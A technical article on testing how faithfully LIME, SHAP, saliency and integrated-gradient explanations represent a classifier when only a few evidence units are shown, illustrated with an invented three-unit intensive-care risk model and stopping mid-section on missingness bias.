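# Measuring the fidelity of LIME, SHAP and saliency explanations when only a few pieces of evidence may be shown

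## What a short explanation claims about a model

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's prediction, computed after training without changing the model. The most common kind gives each part of an input an attribution score for its influence on one prediction. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and saliency maps all produce such scores, whether the parts are words, table columns or regions of an image. Readers usually see only the top few, such as two or three measurements beside a risk alarm, or the "principal reasons" that US law requires a lender to give when it refuses credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines the credit case.

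The fidelity of an explanation is how accurately it represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. Many papers call this "faithfulness", and some call it "correctness".

### From a full record to a short list

The models discussed here are classifiers that return a probability. A threshold turns that probability into a decision. For example, a patient may count as high-risk if the probability is above 0.5. The full-input prediction is the model's output on the complete input, and every fidelity test compares something with it.

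An evidence unit is the smallest piece of input that an explanation shows or hides as a whole. The choice of units limits what an explanation can express. *Tree-of-Evidence* (Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues, 2026) divides the first 24 hours of an intensive-care stay into hourly windows of vital signs and laboratory values, and divides the radiology reports into chunks of about three sentences. If an explanation lists the seventh hour, a reader can't tell whether the heart rate or the oxygen level in that hour mattered. The system also always includes findings from the latest chest X-ray and electrocardiogram in the input, so when it selects five units, the model receives those findings as well.

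The budget, k, is the largest number of units an explanation may show. The short list is the set of units the explanation shows the reader.

A model small enough for mental arithmetic makes all this easier to check. It is invented, and no hospital uses it. It estimates the risk that an intensive-care patient will die, from three evidence units:

- A, a low-blood-pressure reading
- B, a note that repeats the reading
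- C, a high lactate value (lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen)

The probability starts at 0.20. It rises by 0.50 if A or B is present, and by 0.20 if C is present. The threshold is 0.5.

| Units present | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | low risk |
| C | 0.40 | low risk |
| A | 0.70 | high risk |
| B | 0.70 | high risk |
| A, B | 0.70 | high risk |
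| A, C | 0.90 | high risk |
| B, C | 0.90 | high risk |
| A, B, C | 0.90 | high risk |

For a patient whose record holds all three units, the full-input prediction is 0.90. A and B record the same fact, so either adds nothing once the other is present. The invented model also runs with units missing, whereas most real models need a tester to fill the gap with a value such as zero or an average.

### True of the model, convincing to a person

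Suppose a clinician sees the short list A and C beside the alarm. Low blood pressure and high lactate go together in shock, so the list looks sensible. This property is called plausibility, and it depends on the clinician as much as on the list. Now suppose the hospital had instead installed a model that computes its risk from the ward code, but the software still displayed A and C. The clinician would find the list just as convincing, even though it would be false because the model didn't use A or C.

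Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called on researchers to keep such criteria apart. They also wanted faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistically high. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) adds that, of the two properties, only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. People cannot tell whether the model used A and C just by looking at them, so someone has to run the model.

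An explanation can be faithful even if the model is inaccurate. If the patient recovers, the list A and C may still correctly describe how the model arrived at 0.90. People often find out that a model is bad from a faithful explanation of it.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured these properties side by side. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted shortcuts that correlated with the correct label, such as a coloured square in the upper-left corner. As they strengthened the correlation, an ordinary image classifier became more accurate on test images with the same shortcut, which on its own would have looked like improvement, but less accurate on images where the shortcut appeared at random.

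They then trained models with extra objectives that pushed the explanations towards the garment. Agreement with the garment's outline, their measure of plausibility, rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, while accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points on average. Altering the training images raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average, and worked best where the shortcut could be cleanly separated from the garment. Neither kind of gain reliably brought higher fidelity. The shortcuts were synthetic and the images simple, so the effects may differ in size on hospital records. But the experiment shows that training can make explanations look right while the model still uses much the same evidence.

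A faithful explanation does not guarantee that readers will understand the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify a curve from a highlighted stretch of it. The highlight overlapped the region that determined the answer by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Participants did worse at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100, but no worse at 55 than at 70, and the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Fidelity seems to matter to readers, but unevenly, and neither a fidelity score nor a test with people can replace the other.

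### Why the budget is small

"Budget" can refer to two different limits. The budget k limits how many units the reader sees, and the query budget limits how many times a method may run the model while computing the explanation. For the invented model, eight runs cover every combination of units. For 24 hourly windows, there are about 16.8 million combinations, including 42,504 lists of exactly five hours, so a method usually has to sample. A larger query budget takes more computing time but may improve the choice of units. A larger k requires more of the reader's attention. If two methods both display two units, one may have run the model fifty times and the other five thousand, so a fair comparison has to report the number of runs as well as k.

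Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) illustrate the benefit of a small k with a made-up loan application. To guarantee the approval, an explanation might have to fix six conditions, including citizenship, income and length of employment. With k set to 2, income and the ratio of debt to income might do nearly as well. If 2 per cent of the applicants who match on both would get a different decision, the reader loses a little certainty but has four fewer conditions to think about.

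They justify small budgets with psychology, writing that people can hold about seven separate items in short-term memory and can handle only four or five interacting variables. The seven comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which also describes how people stretch the limit by grouping items into chunks. But Miller himself suspected that the sevens he had collected were "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, later work by Cowan lowered the estimate to about four chunks, and *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the central store of young adults at three to five meaningful items.

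A separate limit, on interacting variables, is probably more relevant to explanations. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, argue that the number of items matters less than the number of variables a person has to relate at once. In their example of choosing a restaurant, the money in one's pocket narrows the choice, the importance of the occasion changes how much the money matters, and hunger changes both. Counting the restaurant, that is four related variables, which is where they place the soft limit. People get past it by splitting a problem into steps or by merging variables, though merging hides some of the relations. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) reports an experiment in which participants interpreted graphs of statistical interactions. Accuracy and speed dropped between three-way and four-way interactions, and performance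 on five-way interactions was no better than chance.

Length alone is therefore a crude measure of how difficult a short list is to understand. A reader can take in units with separate effects one at a time, but has to consider A and B in the invented model together, because A's effect depends on whether B is present.

None of these experiments used explanations of a classifier, and there is little direct evidence on the right length. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a user study by Ramaswamy and co-authors on explanations built from visual concepts. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts, and accuracy was highest with at most 8. For tabular data, *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) says researchers still have to test how explanation size affects people's performance.

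Showing fewer attributes may not always be better. In experiments with simulated users, *CoAX* (2026) found that showing more attributes lowered understanding when no explanation came with them, but raised it when they came with attribution scores. Simulated users are weak evidence about real ones. The case for small budgets supports showing only a few attributes, but it doesn't single out k = 2 or k = 5. Reports on the fidelity of a short list should state the k used, and preferably test several.

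### Three claims, three tests

A list of units becomes a statement about a model only when someone interprets it, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that the form of the explanation does not settle the interpretation. Someone who sees "A, C" beside an alarm could take it to mean that these units suffice for the decision, or that the decision depends on them. If numbers accompany the units, the list may also mean that each unit has a certain weight. The invented model shows how much these claims differ.

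A test of **sufficiency** keeps the listed units, removes the rest and runs the model again. With A alone, the probability falls from 0.90 on the full record to 0.70, but the patient is still high-risk. With A and C, it stays at 0.90. A claim of sufficiency can therefore mean that the list reproduces only the decision or, more strongly, that it reproduces the probability as well.

In formal work on explanation, Koriche and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which the decision must stay the same whatever values the other features take. A alone passes this too, since nothing in this model lowers the risk and every row of the table that contains A is therefore above the threshold. When a record contains findings that lower the risk, a list can suffice while the tester blanks out the rest of the record but fail once those findings are restored.

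To test **dependence**, the tester removes the listed units and keeps everything else. Without A and C, the note B remains and the probability is 0.70. The patient is still classified as high-risk, so the decision did not depend on that pair. Without A and B, only C remains, the probability falls to 0.40, and the decision changes.

A nurse who discovers that the blood-pressure cuff was faulty might delete reading A, expecting the alarm to clear. The probability would stay at 0.90 because the note still repeats the false reading. A list that names A correctly identifies it as sufficient for a high-risk decision, but does not help predict the effect of deleting it.

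The two tests can also rank the same lists in opposite orders. When only the listed evidence is kept, A and C rank above A and B, with a remaining probability of 0.90 compared with 0.70. When the listed evidence is removed, A and B rank higher because the probability drops by 0.50, compared with 0.20 for A and C. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between the standard measures of sufficiency and dependence, and between each of these and a common measure for weights. The tests measure different properties of the model, so more data or more careful computation will not remove the disagreement.

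**Weights.** A set of units without weights gives neither the direction nor the size of each unit's effect. In another made-up example from Koriche and colleagues, a borrower is offered an interest rate of 8 per cent. A low debt ratio contributes minus 3 points and a short credit history plus 11. Listing both factors without the numbers would hide that the low debt ratio helped the borrower.

Assigning weights is a stronger claim, and testing it takes more comparisons. The tester removes various combinations of units and checks whether the weights predict the resulting changes. Suppose an explanation gives A a weight of 0.50 and C a weight of 0.20. These weights correctly predict the effect of adding A and then C to an empty record, which raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.70 to 0.90. But they also predict that removing A from the full record lowers the probability by 0.50, when it actually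 changes nothing. Splitting the 0.50 equally between A and B correctly predicts the effect of removing both, but predicts a drop of 0.25 for removing A alone, where the actual drop is zero.

Adding up one fixed weight per piece of evidence cannot match all eight rows, because A alone adds 0.50, B alone adds 0.50, and the two together also add 0.50. Any single number for A therefore summarizes several effects, and whether it is a good summary depends on which removals the reader has in mind.

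LIME, SHAP and saliency methods score every unit, and somebody then makes the short list by keeping the top k. Nnamdi and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP have no built-in step that selects a set. The units on the list are therefore those with the highest estimated weights, but the reader may well take the list as a claim of sufficiency or dependence, which nobody has tested.

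## How LIME, SHAP and saliency score evidence

The top k units depend on how a method computes its scores, so LIME, SHAP and saliency can rank different units first for the same record and model.

The function f(S) is the probability the model returns when only the units in the set S are present. In the invented model, f(A, C) is 0.90 and f(C) is 0.40. When a real model needs a filler for absent units, the choice of filler can change a word's rank. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) reports this for a one-line film review.

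### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a complicated model may be roughly linear in the neighbourhood of one input, even if it is nothing like linear overall. LIME describes the input as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each unit that is present. It draws random subsets of the units, first deciding how many to keep and then which, and runs the model on each subset. Then it fits a linear model g to the outputs, giving more weight to subsets that resemble the original. The fitted coefficients are the attribution scores. Formally, the explanation is the g that minimizes

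$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The first term measures how badly g reproduces the model's outputs on the samples z. Each sample's weight π falls as its distance D from the original x grows, at a rate set by the kernel width σ. Ribeiro and colleagues used cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. When σ is small, only samples that lack very few units have much weight.

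The complexity penalty Ω enforces the budget k by being zero if g has at most k non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. Finding the best g within this budget exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate it in two steps. They pick k units with Lasso, a regression whose penalty drives some coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

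The original LIME uses the Lasso to select units during the fit, so the remark by Nnamdi and colleagues that LIME lacks a selection step applies only to versions without the Lasso. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, for example, used ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without removing any, so every word gets a score and words are selected afterwards. The Lasso picks the units whose presence or absence best predicts the outputs across all the samples. It doesn't check that these units reproduce the prediction when the rest are removed. Its criterion differs from that of sparse fits constrained to match the prediction.

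A list made this way can still be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the influential words. These three words were enough to show that the classifier was relying on message headers, a fault that the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

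The LIME paper also describes where the method fails. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear g that is faithful to it. Some behaviour also can't be expressed in the chosen units. For example, if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", hiding one patch of the picture after another will not reveal the reason.

The invented model has such a bend, because A and B overlap. Suppose the samples keep each unit independently with probability q, all samples count equally, and the fit includes an intercept. (This sampler is simpler than the original one, but it gives a formula.) The coefficient of A is then the average output with A minus the average output without it. A adds 0.50 when B is absent and nothing when B is present, and B is absent in a share 1 − q of the samples. The scores are therefore

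- A: 0.5(1 − q)
- B: 0.5(1 − q)
- C: 0.20

At q = 0.5, A and B get 0.25 each and rank above C, but at q = 0.8 they get 0.10 each and rank below it. C ranks first when q exceeds 0.6.

In real LIME, the kernel width σ has much the same effect as q. With Euclidean distance on the row of ones and zeros, D² is the number of units removed, so each removal multiplies a sample's weight by exp(−1/σ²). If each of the eight subsets enters the fit once, this weighting is equivalent to keeping each unit independently with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). The top-scoring unit changes at a width of about 1.57. A and B each score 0.22 with σ = 2 and 0.13 with σ = 1.

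Changing the kernel width, a setting most readers never see, changes the short list even though the patient and the model stay the same. At k = 2, the wide kernel lists A and B, which keep the probability at 0.70, while the narrow kernel lists C and one of the blood-pressure units, which keep it at 0.90. At k = 1, the wide kernel does better. It lists a blood-pressure unit, which alone gives 0.70 and a high-risk decision, while the narrow kernel lists C, which alone gives 0.40 and the wrong decision.

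A linear fit also doesn't have to match the prediction it explains. At q = 0.5 the intercept is 0.325, so the fitted model gives the full record a "probability" of 1.025. It accounts for about 73 per cent of the variation in the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of the fit's quality alongside the explanation, which seems sensible because the scores don't show how well the model fits.

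"LIME" now covers a family of methods. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 48 variants, grouped by which of four steps they change: making the units, drawing the samples, fitting the scores or presenting the result. OptiLIME chooses the kernel width automatically, trading stability against fidelity. QLIME replaces the linear model with a quadratic one. A quadratic with a product term for A and B would reproduce all eight rows of the invented model exactly. The survey found code for only about half of the methods, and many papers compared their variant only with standard LIME. A report that names LIME without the variant and kernel width therefore leaves out much of what determined the list.

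### SHAP

SHAP is based on a method from game theory, proposed by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a team's earnings among its members when what each one adds depends on who else is there. Researchers had used these Shapley values to explain predictions before Lundberg and Lee (2017) made them the basis of a general method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

Imagine adding the units to an empty record one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the probability changes when unit i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

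$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr)$$

N is the set of all M units, and |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the units in S arrive before i.

The invented model has six possible orders of A, B and C. A comes before B in three of them and adds 0.50 each time. In the other three, B is already present, so A adds nothing. A's value is therefore 0.25, and so is B's. C adds 0.20 in every order.

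Together with the probability for the empty record, these scores add up to the prediction: 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.90. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that, among explanations consisting of a constant plus one score per unit, only Shapley values have both this property and two others. The first is that a unit missing from the input gets a score of zero. The second is that a unit's score does not fall if the model changes so that the unit's contribution rises or stays the same in every context. LIME's usual settings break local accuracy, the second of these other properties, or both.

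The theorem assumes that "missing" has already been defined. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of these methods, that different definitions give different Shapley values whenever the features are correlated. The SHAP score is therefore unique only after someone has chosen a definition.

**KernelSHAP.** Exact Shapley values need the model's output on every subset, which is rarely affordable. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same values also solve a regression much like LIME's, without the sparsity penalty and with a particular weight for each subset:

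$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|z|<M}\pi(z)\Bigl(f(z)-\phi_0-\sum_{i}\phi_i z_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

Here |z| is the number of units present in the sample. The formula would give the empty and full records infinite weight, so the method uses them as constraints instead. φ₀ must equal the output on the empty record, and φ₀ plus all the scores must equal the output on the full record.

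The invented model is small enough to solve by hand. With three units, each of the six intermediate subsets has a weight of one third. If A and B each score s, the constraints give C a score of 0.70 − 2s, and the squared errors over the six subsets add up to 2(0.5 − s)² + 2(2s − 0.5)² + 2s². This sum is smallest at s = 0.25, which gives C a score of 0.20, as before.

For longer records, the Shapley kernel's weights are quite unlike LIME's. With 24 hourly windows, a subset holding a single hour weighs about 700,000 times as much as any one subset holding twelve, partly because there are 2.7 million subsets of twelve. The Shapley kernel gives the same weight to a subset that lacks only one hour as to one that holds only one, whereas LIME's kernel favours nearly complete records.

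In practice, KernelSHAP samples subsets. Delaunay used at most 512 per text and switched off an optional Lasso step that discards weak units, so that the results remained plain least-squares estimates for every word. Tree-based models, which are common for tabular data, need no sampling. Sarpong and Commey describe TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

Local accuracy holds for the complete list of scores. If the list is cut at k = 2, the reader sees only A and B, with scores of 0.25 each. Added to the starting value of 0.20, these make 0.70, which is 0.20 less than the prediction. Software could correct the total by adding a line for "all other evidence: +0.20".

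It would not make the scores predict the model's output on the short list alone. The scores for A and C plus the starting value add up to 0.65, but the model returns 0.90 for that pair. For A alone the sum is 0.45, which is below the threshold, but the model returns 0.70 and a high-risk decision. A's score of 0.25 is an average that includes orders in which B was added before A, so it doesn't apply to a list without B.

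For the same reason, the units with the highest Shapley values don't always make the best set. A and B each score higher than C, but A and C are the better pair to keep. Sarpong and Commey cite similar counterexamples from Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen's work on choosing features for a whole dataset. Shapley's axioms concern the fair division of a total and don't address picking a subset.

**Probability or log-odds.** A tester also has to choose whether to divide up the probability or the log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. Delaunay describes a triage note with two warning signs, either of which would be enough. Deleting one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943.

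On the invented model, this choice alone changes the ranking. Shapley values computed from the log-odds of the same eight outputs are 1.178 for A, 1.178 for B and 1.227 for C. C moves to first place because the step from 0.70 to 0.90 is larger in log-odds than the step from 0.20 to 0.40.

Delaunay tested log-odds and probability scores on language-model classifiers whose instructions contained planted rules, such as "answer *immediate* if either of these two code words appears". For these either-or rules, log-odds scores recovered the interaction between the words in 89.3 to 100 per cent of cases, and probability scores in 57.1 to 82.1 per cent. This is a good reason to prefer log-odds when evidence is redundant and the model assigns a very high probability to its answer, but the result comes from one preprint and concerns interactions between words, not short lists of evidence. If the audit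 is about the displayed probability, probability scores are easier to relate to it.

### Saliency and integrated gradients

LIME and KernelSHAP need only the model's outputs. Gradient methods use its internals and are much cheaper, since a single backward pass through a neural network gives the slope of the output with respect to every input value at once. Plain saliency is that slope, with or without its sign:

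$$s_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\qquad\text{or}\qquad s_i=\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

To take a slope, the invented model needs values between "absent" and "present". The multilinear extension, a construction by the game theorist Guillermo Owen, supplies them by treating each unit's value as the probability that it is present and computing the expected output. With lower-case letters for the values, this gives

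$$f(a,b,c)=0.20+0.50\,(a+b-ab)+0.20\,c$$

The slopes are 0.50(1 − b) for A, 0.50(1 − a) for B and 0.20 for C. At the full record, where all three values are 1, they are 0, 0 and 0.20. When one blood-pressure unit is fully present, a small change to the other makes no difference.

Deleting one unit at a time from the full record gives the same three numbers, and LIME's scores approach them as q approaches 1. Delaunay identifies this failure to detect redundant evidence as the main weakness of leave-one-out scoring. If only one unit could be shown, saliency would select C, though the model still classifies the patient as low-risk from C alone.

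Plain gradients have a second awkward feature, which is that they depend on the units of measurement. One millimole of lactate per litre is about nine milligrams per decilitre, so if a hospital switches from the first unit to the second, the slope for lactate shrinks to a ninth even though the predictions stay the same. Multiplying the slope by the input value removes the problem:

$$s_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

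Every value in the invented record is 1, so the input-times-gradient scores are again 0, 0 and 0.20. They add up to 0.20, but the probability rose by 0.70 between the empty and the full record. Sarpong and Commey point out that these scores are guaranteed to add up to the whole change only if the model is linear.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), address the masking by measuring the slope all along the way. The method starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. It moves in a straight line to the actual input and adds up the slopes it meets:

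$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Software approximates the integral with a sum, typically of 20 to 300 steps. By the chain rule, the slopes multiplied by the distances moved add up to the rate at which the output changes along the line, so the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). The 2017 paper calls this property completeness and describes it as particularly desirable when people use the model's numeric output, not only the top label, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data.

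The values a, b and c rise together from 0 (the empty record) to 1. When they reach α, A's slope is 0.50(1 − α), which averages 0.25 over the whole path. A and B therefore each get 0.25, and C gets 0.20.

These equal the Shapley values because the slope at α is A's average effect when each other unit is present with probability α, and averaging over all α from 0 to 1 produces exactly the weights in Shapley's formula. The match depends on the multilinear extension, however, and a neural network need not follow it between "absent" and "present". Suppose the model used a² wherever the formula has a, so that a half-strength reading A counted for a quarter. All eight rows of the table would stay the same, and so would the Shapley values computed from them, but the integrated gradients would be 0.17 for A and 0.33 for B.

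The baseline matters just as much. If it already contains the note B, only A and C change along the path. A and B then score 0 and C scores 0.20. The total, 0.20, is the difference between the model's output for the full record and its output for a record holding only B. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example using the product of two features, where changing the baseline moves the credit from an even split to one feature alone. One variant, expected gradients, averages over many baselines drawn from the data. Guided integrated gradients and blur integrated gradients replace the straight line with another path.

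The original paper claimed that its properties identify integrated gradients as the only suitable method. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later researchers found counterexamples to those claims. It provides four new sets of axioms, each of which identifies the method uniquely within a stated class. The method therefore has a sound mathematical basis, but the proofs don't determine the baseline, which the user must choose.

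### From pixels and tokens to evidence units

Perturbation methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP can score evidence units directly. Knab and colleagues describe the usual choices: columns for tables, words or tokens (words or fragments of words) for text, and superpixels (patches cut out by a segmentation algorithm) for images. Gradient methods produce scores at the finest level the network handles. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, and a language model represents each token as a vector of hundreds of numbers. Each number gets its own slope, so someone has to combine the slopes within each unit before choosing five units to show.

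For example, a model might read a four-word note and one laboratory value, with scores of +0.30, −0.25, +0.05 and 0 for the words and +0.20 for the laboratory value.

| Pooling rule | Note | Laboratory value | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum of signed scores | 0.10 | 0.20 | laboratory value |
| sum of absolute scores | 0.60 | 0.20 | note |
| mean of absolute scores | 0.15 | 0.20 | laboratory value |

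Summing absolute scores favours large units, because every extra word or pixel can only add to the total, while averaging favours small, concentrated ones. XRAI, an image method that Sarpong and Commey describe, adds up the integrated gradients in each region and divides by the region's area. Only the signed sum preserves completeness, the property that the unit scores add up to the change in the output.

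Pooling after scoring also differs from merging before scoring. Merging A and B into a single unit, "evidence of low blood pressure", removes the overlap, so LIME and SHAP both give the merged unit 0.50 and C 0.20 at any kernel width. Adding the saliency scores of A and B gives 0 + 0 = 0, even though removing both lowers the probability by 0.50.

Using finer units doesn't necessarily make an explanation more faithful, either. Delaunay scored texts both by whole words and by the fragments the model processes, which can split a blood-pressure reading such as 68/40 into several pieces. On tests that removed or kept the top-scoring units, the results differed by no more than 0.03. Whole words are easier to read and, in that experiment, were nearly as faithful.

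The sign of a score also matters when an explanation shows only the top k pieces of evidence. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu from a patient's symptoms. "Sneeze" and "headache" support the prediction, while "no fatigue" counts against it. Ranking by signed score favours the supporting symptoms, so a small k would probably exclude "no fatigue". Ranking by absolute score could include it, but if the display omits the signs, a reader will think it supported flu. In their image examples, Ribeiro and colleagues highlighted only the patches with positive weight.

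Taking absolute values also makes it harder to say what a SmoothGrad map represents. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle in saliency maps by averaging them over noisy copies of the input. The average of signed slopes is exactly the slope of a smoothed version of the model, but Sarpong and Commey note that the average of absolute slopes isn't the slope of any smoothed model.

### One record, several rankings

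These are the scores for the invented patient:

| Score | A | B | C | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | average change when the unit arrives, over all orders |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | slope added up from the empty to the full record |
| LIME, q = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | average effect when each other unit is present half the time |
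| LIME, q = 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | average effect in fairly complete records |
| Saliency, or input times gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | effect of a small change to the full record |
| Shapley value, log-odds | 1.178 | 1.178 | 1.227 | average change in log-odds when the unit arrives |

All the rows are correct, but they suit different purposes. The nurse who deletes the faulty reading A needs the saliency row, which correctly predicts no change. Someone dividing the rise from 0.20 to 0.90 among the three findings needs the Shapley row. Saliency would badly mislead them because it leaves 0.50 of the rise unexplained. No row identifies the pair of findings that best preserves the prediction for a doctor who can read only two, because every row scores findings one at a time.

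Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods differ in their baseline, path or way of removing evidence, a disagreement between them reflects those choices and not the model. This is a fair warning against declaring one method wrong, but it goes a little too far. If the effects of A, B and C simply added up, every row on the probability scale would be identical, whatever the value of q. The gap between 0.25 and 0 for A therefore also reflects the model, because it shows that A's effect depends on what else is in the record. An auditor who sees such a gap has reason to remove units together as well as one at a time.

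## How evidence is removed for a fidelity test

Most fidelity tests run the model on an input with some of its units missing. A sufficiency test hides everything except the k units on the short list, so when k is small the model receives very little of the input. For example, a list of five hours from a 24-hour record leaves out 19. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) kept as little as 5 per cent of each text.

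Unlike the invented model, most real models can't run with missing inputs. A network built for 40 laboratory values can't run on only two, so the other 38 have to be filled in. The absence operator is the rule for what to fill them with.

### What takes the place of a missing unit

The common operators make different assumptions:

- **Deletion** takes the unit out and closes the gap. It suits text and models that accept inputs of any length, and it assumes that what remains keeps its meaning. A triage note in Delaunay's audit contains the sentence "Blood pressure is 68/40 mmHg with cold, clammy skin." Without the reading, this becomes "Blood pressure is mmHg with cold, clammy skin." Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" would create a new symptom.
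- **Zeroing** sets a number, a pixel or a word's internal vector to zero. It assumes that the model treats zero as the absence of information, but a black pixel may also be a dark part of a scan.
- **A mask symbol** puts a placeholder where the word was, so the other words keep their positions. It assumes that the model learned in training to treat the placeholder as "unknown". Transformers, the networks behind most language models, offer a related option, which is to switch off attention to the hidden positions.
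- **An average** fills the gap with the mean over the dataset. It assumes that an average value is neutral, although an average lactate is good news about a patient in shock.
- **Marginal sampling** draws the hidden values from other records at random and averages the outputs. It ignores any relation between the hidden and the visible units, so it can produce patients who could not exist.
- **Conditional sampling** draws only from records that agree with the visible units. The results look realistic, but the tester needs a good model of the data, and the visible units now bring back some of the evidence that the tester meant to hide.

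Adding numbers to the invented record shows how much this choice matters. Let A be a systolic blood pressure of 68, B the note that repeats it, and C a lactate of 6.0. The model treats a pressure below 90 as low and a lactate above 4 as high. The hospital averages are 120 for pressure and 1.8 for lactate. Ten per cent of patients have low pressure, 10 per cent have high lactate, and 6 per cent have both. When the tester hides both A and B, the note gets the same replacement as the reading.

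| What replaces the hidden units | Only A visible | Only C visible |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (the model accepts gaps) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| zero | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| the hospital average | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| values from random patients | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| values from patients who match on the visible unit | 0.82 | 0.70 |

With only C visible, the decision depends on the removal operator. Zeroing leaves the probability at 0.90 because a pressure of zero is below 90. It replaces the evidence of low blood pressure with a more extreme reading instead of removing it. In the last row, 60 per cent of the patients with high lactate also have low pressure, so the average output is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70.

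Both 0.40 and 0.70 are valid. The software would display 0.40 for a record that held only the lactate, and 0.70 is its average output for patients with high lactate. An auditor who wants to know what the model computes from C should prefer 0.40, because using 0.70 would attribute to C information that the model gets from A and B.

### The out-of-distribution problem

A sentence with two words left among the mask symbols, or a photograph that is 95 per cent black, is out of distribution, meaning that nothing like it occurred in the training data. If the probability falls on such an input, the hidden evidence may have mattered, or the model may behave erratically on strange inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made this ambiguity their main argument against testing a model on kinds of input it was never trained on, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

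Hase and colleagues think the argument needs to be more precise. They point out that, for one trained model, there is no doubt that replacing the words caused the output to change. They object instead that outputs on strange inputs depend on things readers don't expect an explanation to reflect, such as the random starting weights.

They illustrate this with a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Hiding the word leaves only the mask symbol, which never occurred in training, so the model's output for it is largely arbitrary. Suppose two training runs both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask symbol 0.90 and the other 0.20. The measured importance of "good" is then 0.05 in one run and 0.75 in the other, even though both models give the same output for the word.

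This can spoil comparisons between explanation methods. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary removal test sometimes scored completely random explanations above ones that matched the known correct answer.

### Missingness bias

Errors on reduced inputs are often biased in one direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant patches changed its prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

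Missingness bias is a systematic shift of this kind, caused by the way evidence is removed. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, introduced the measure that Sridhar and colleagues use:

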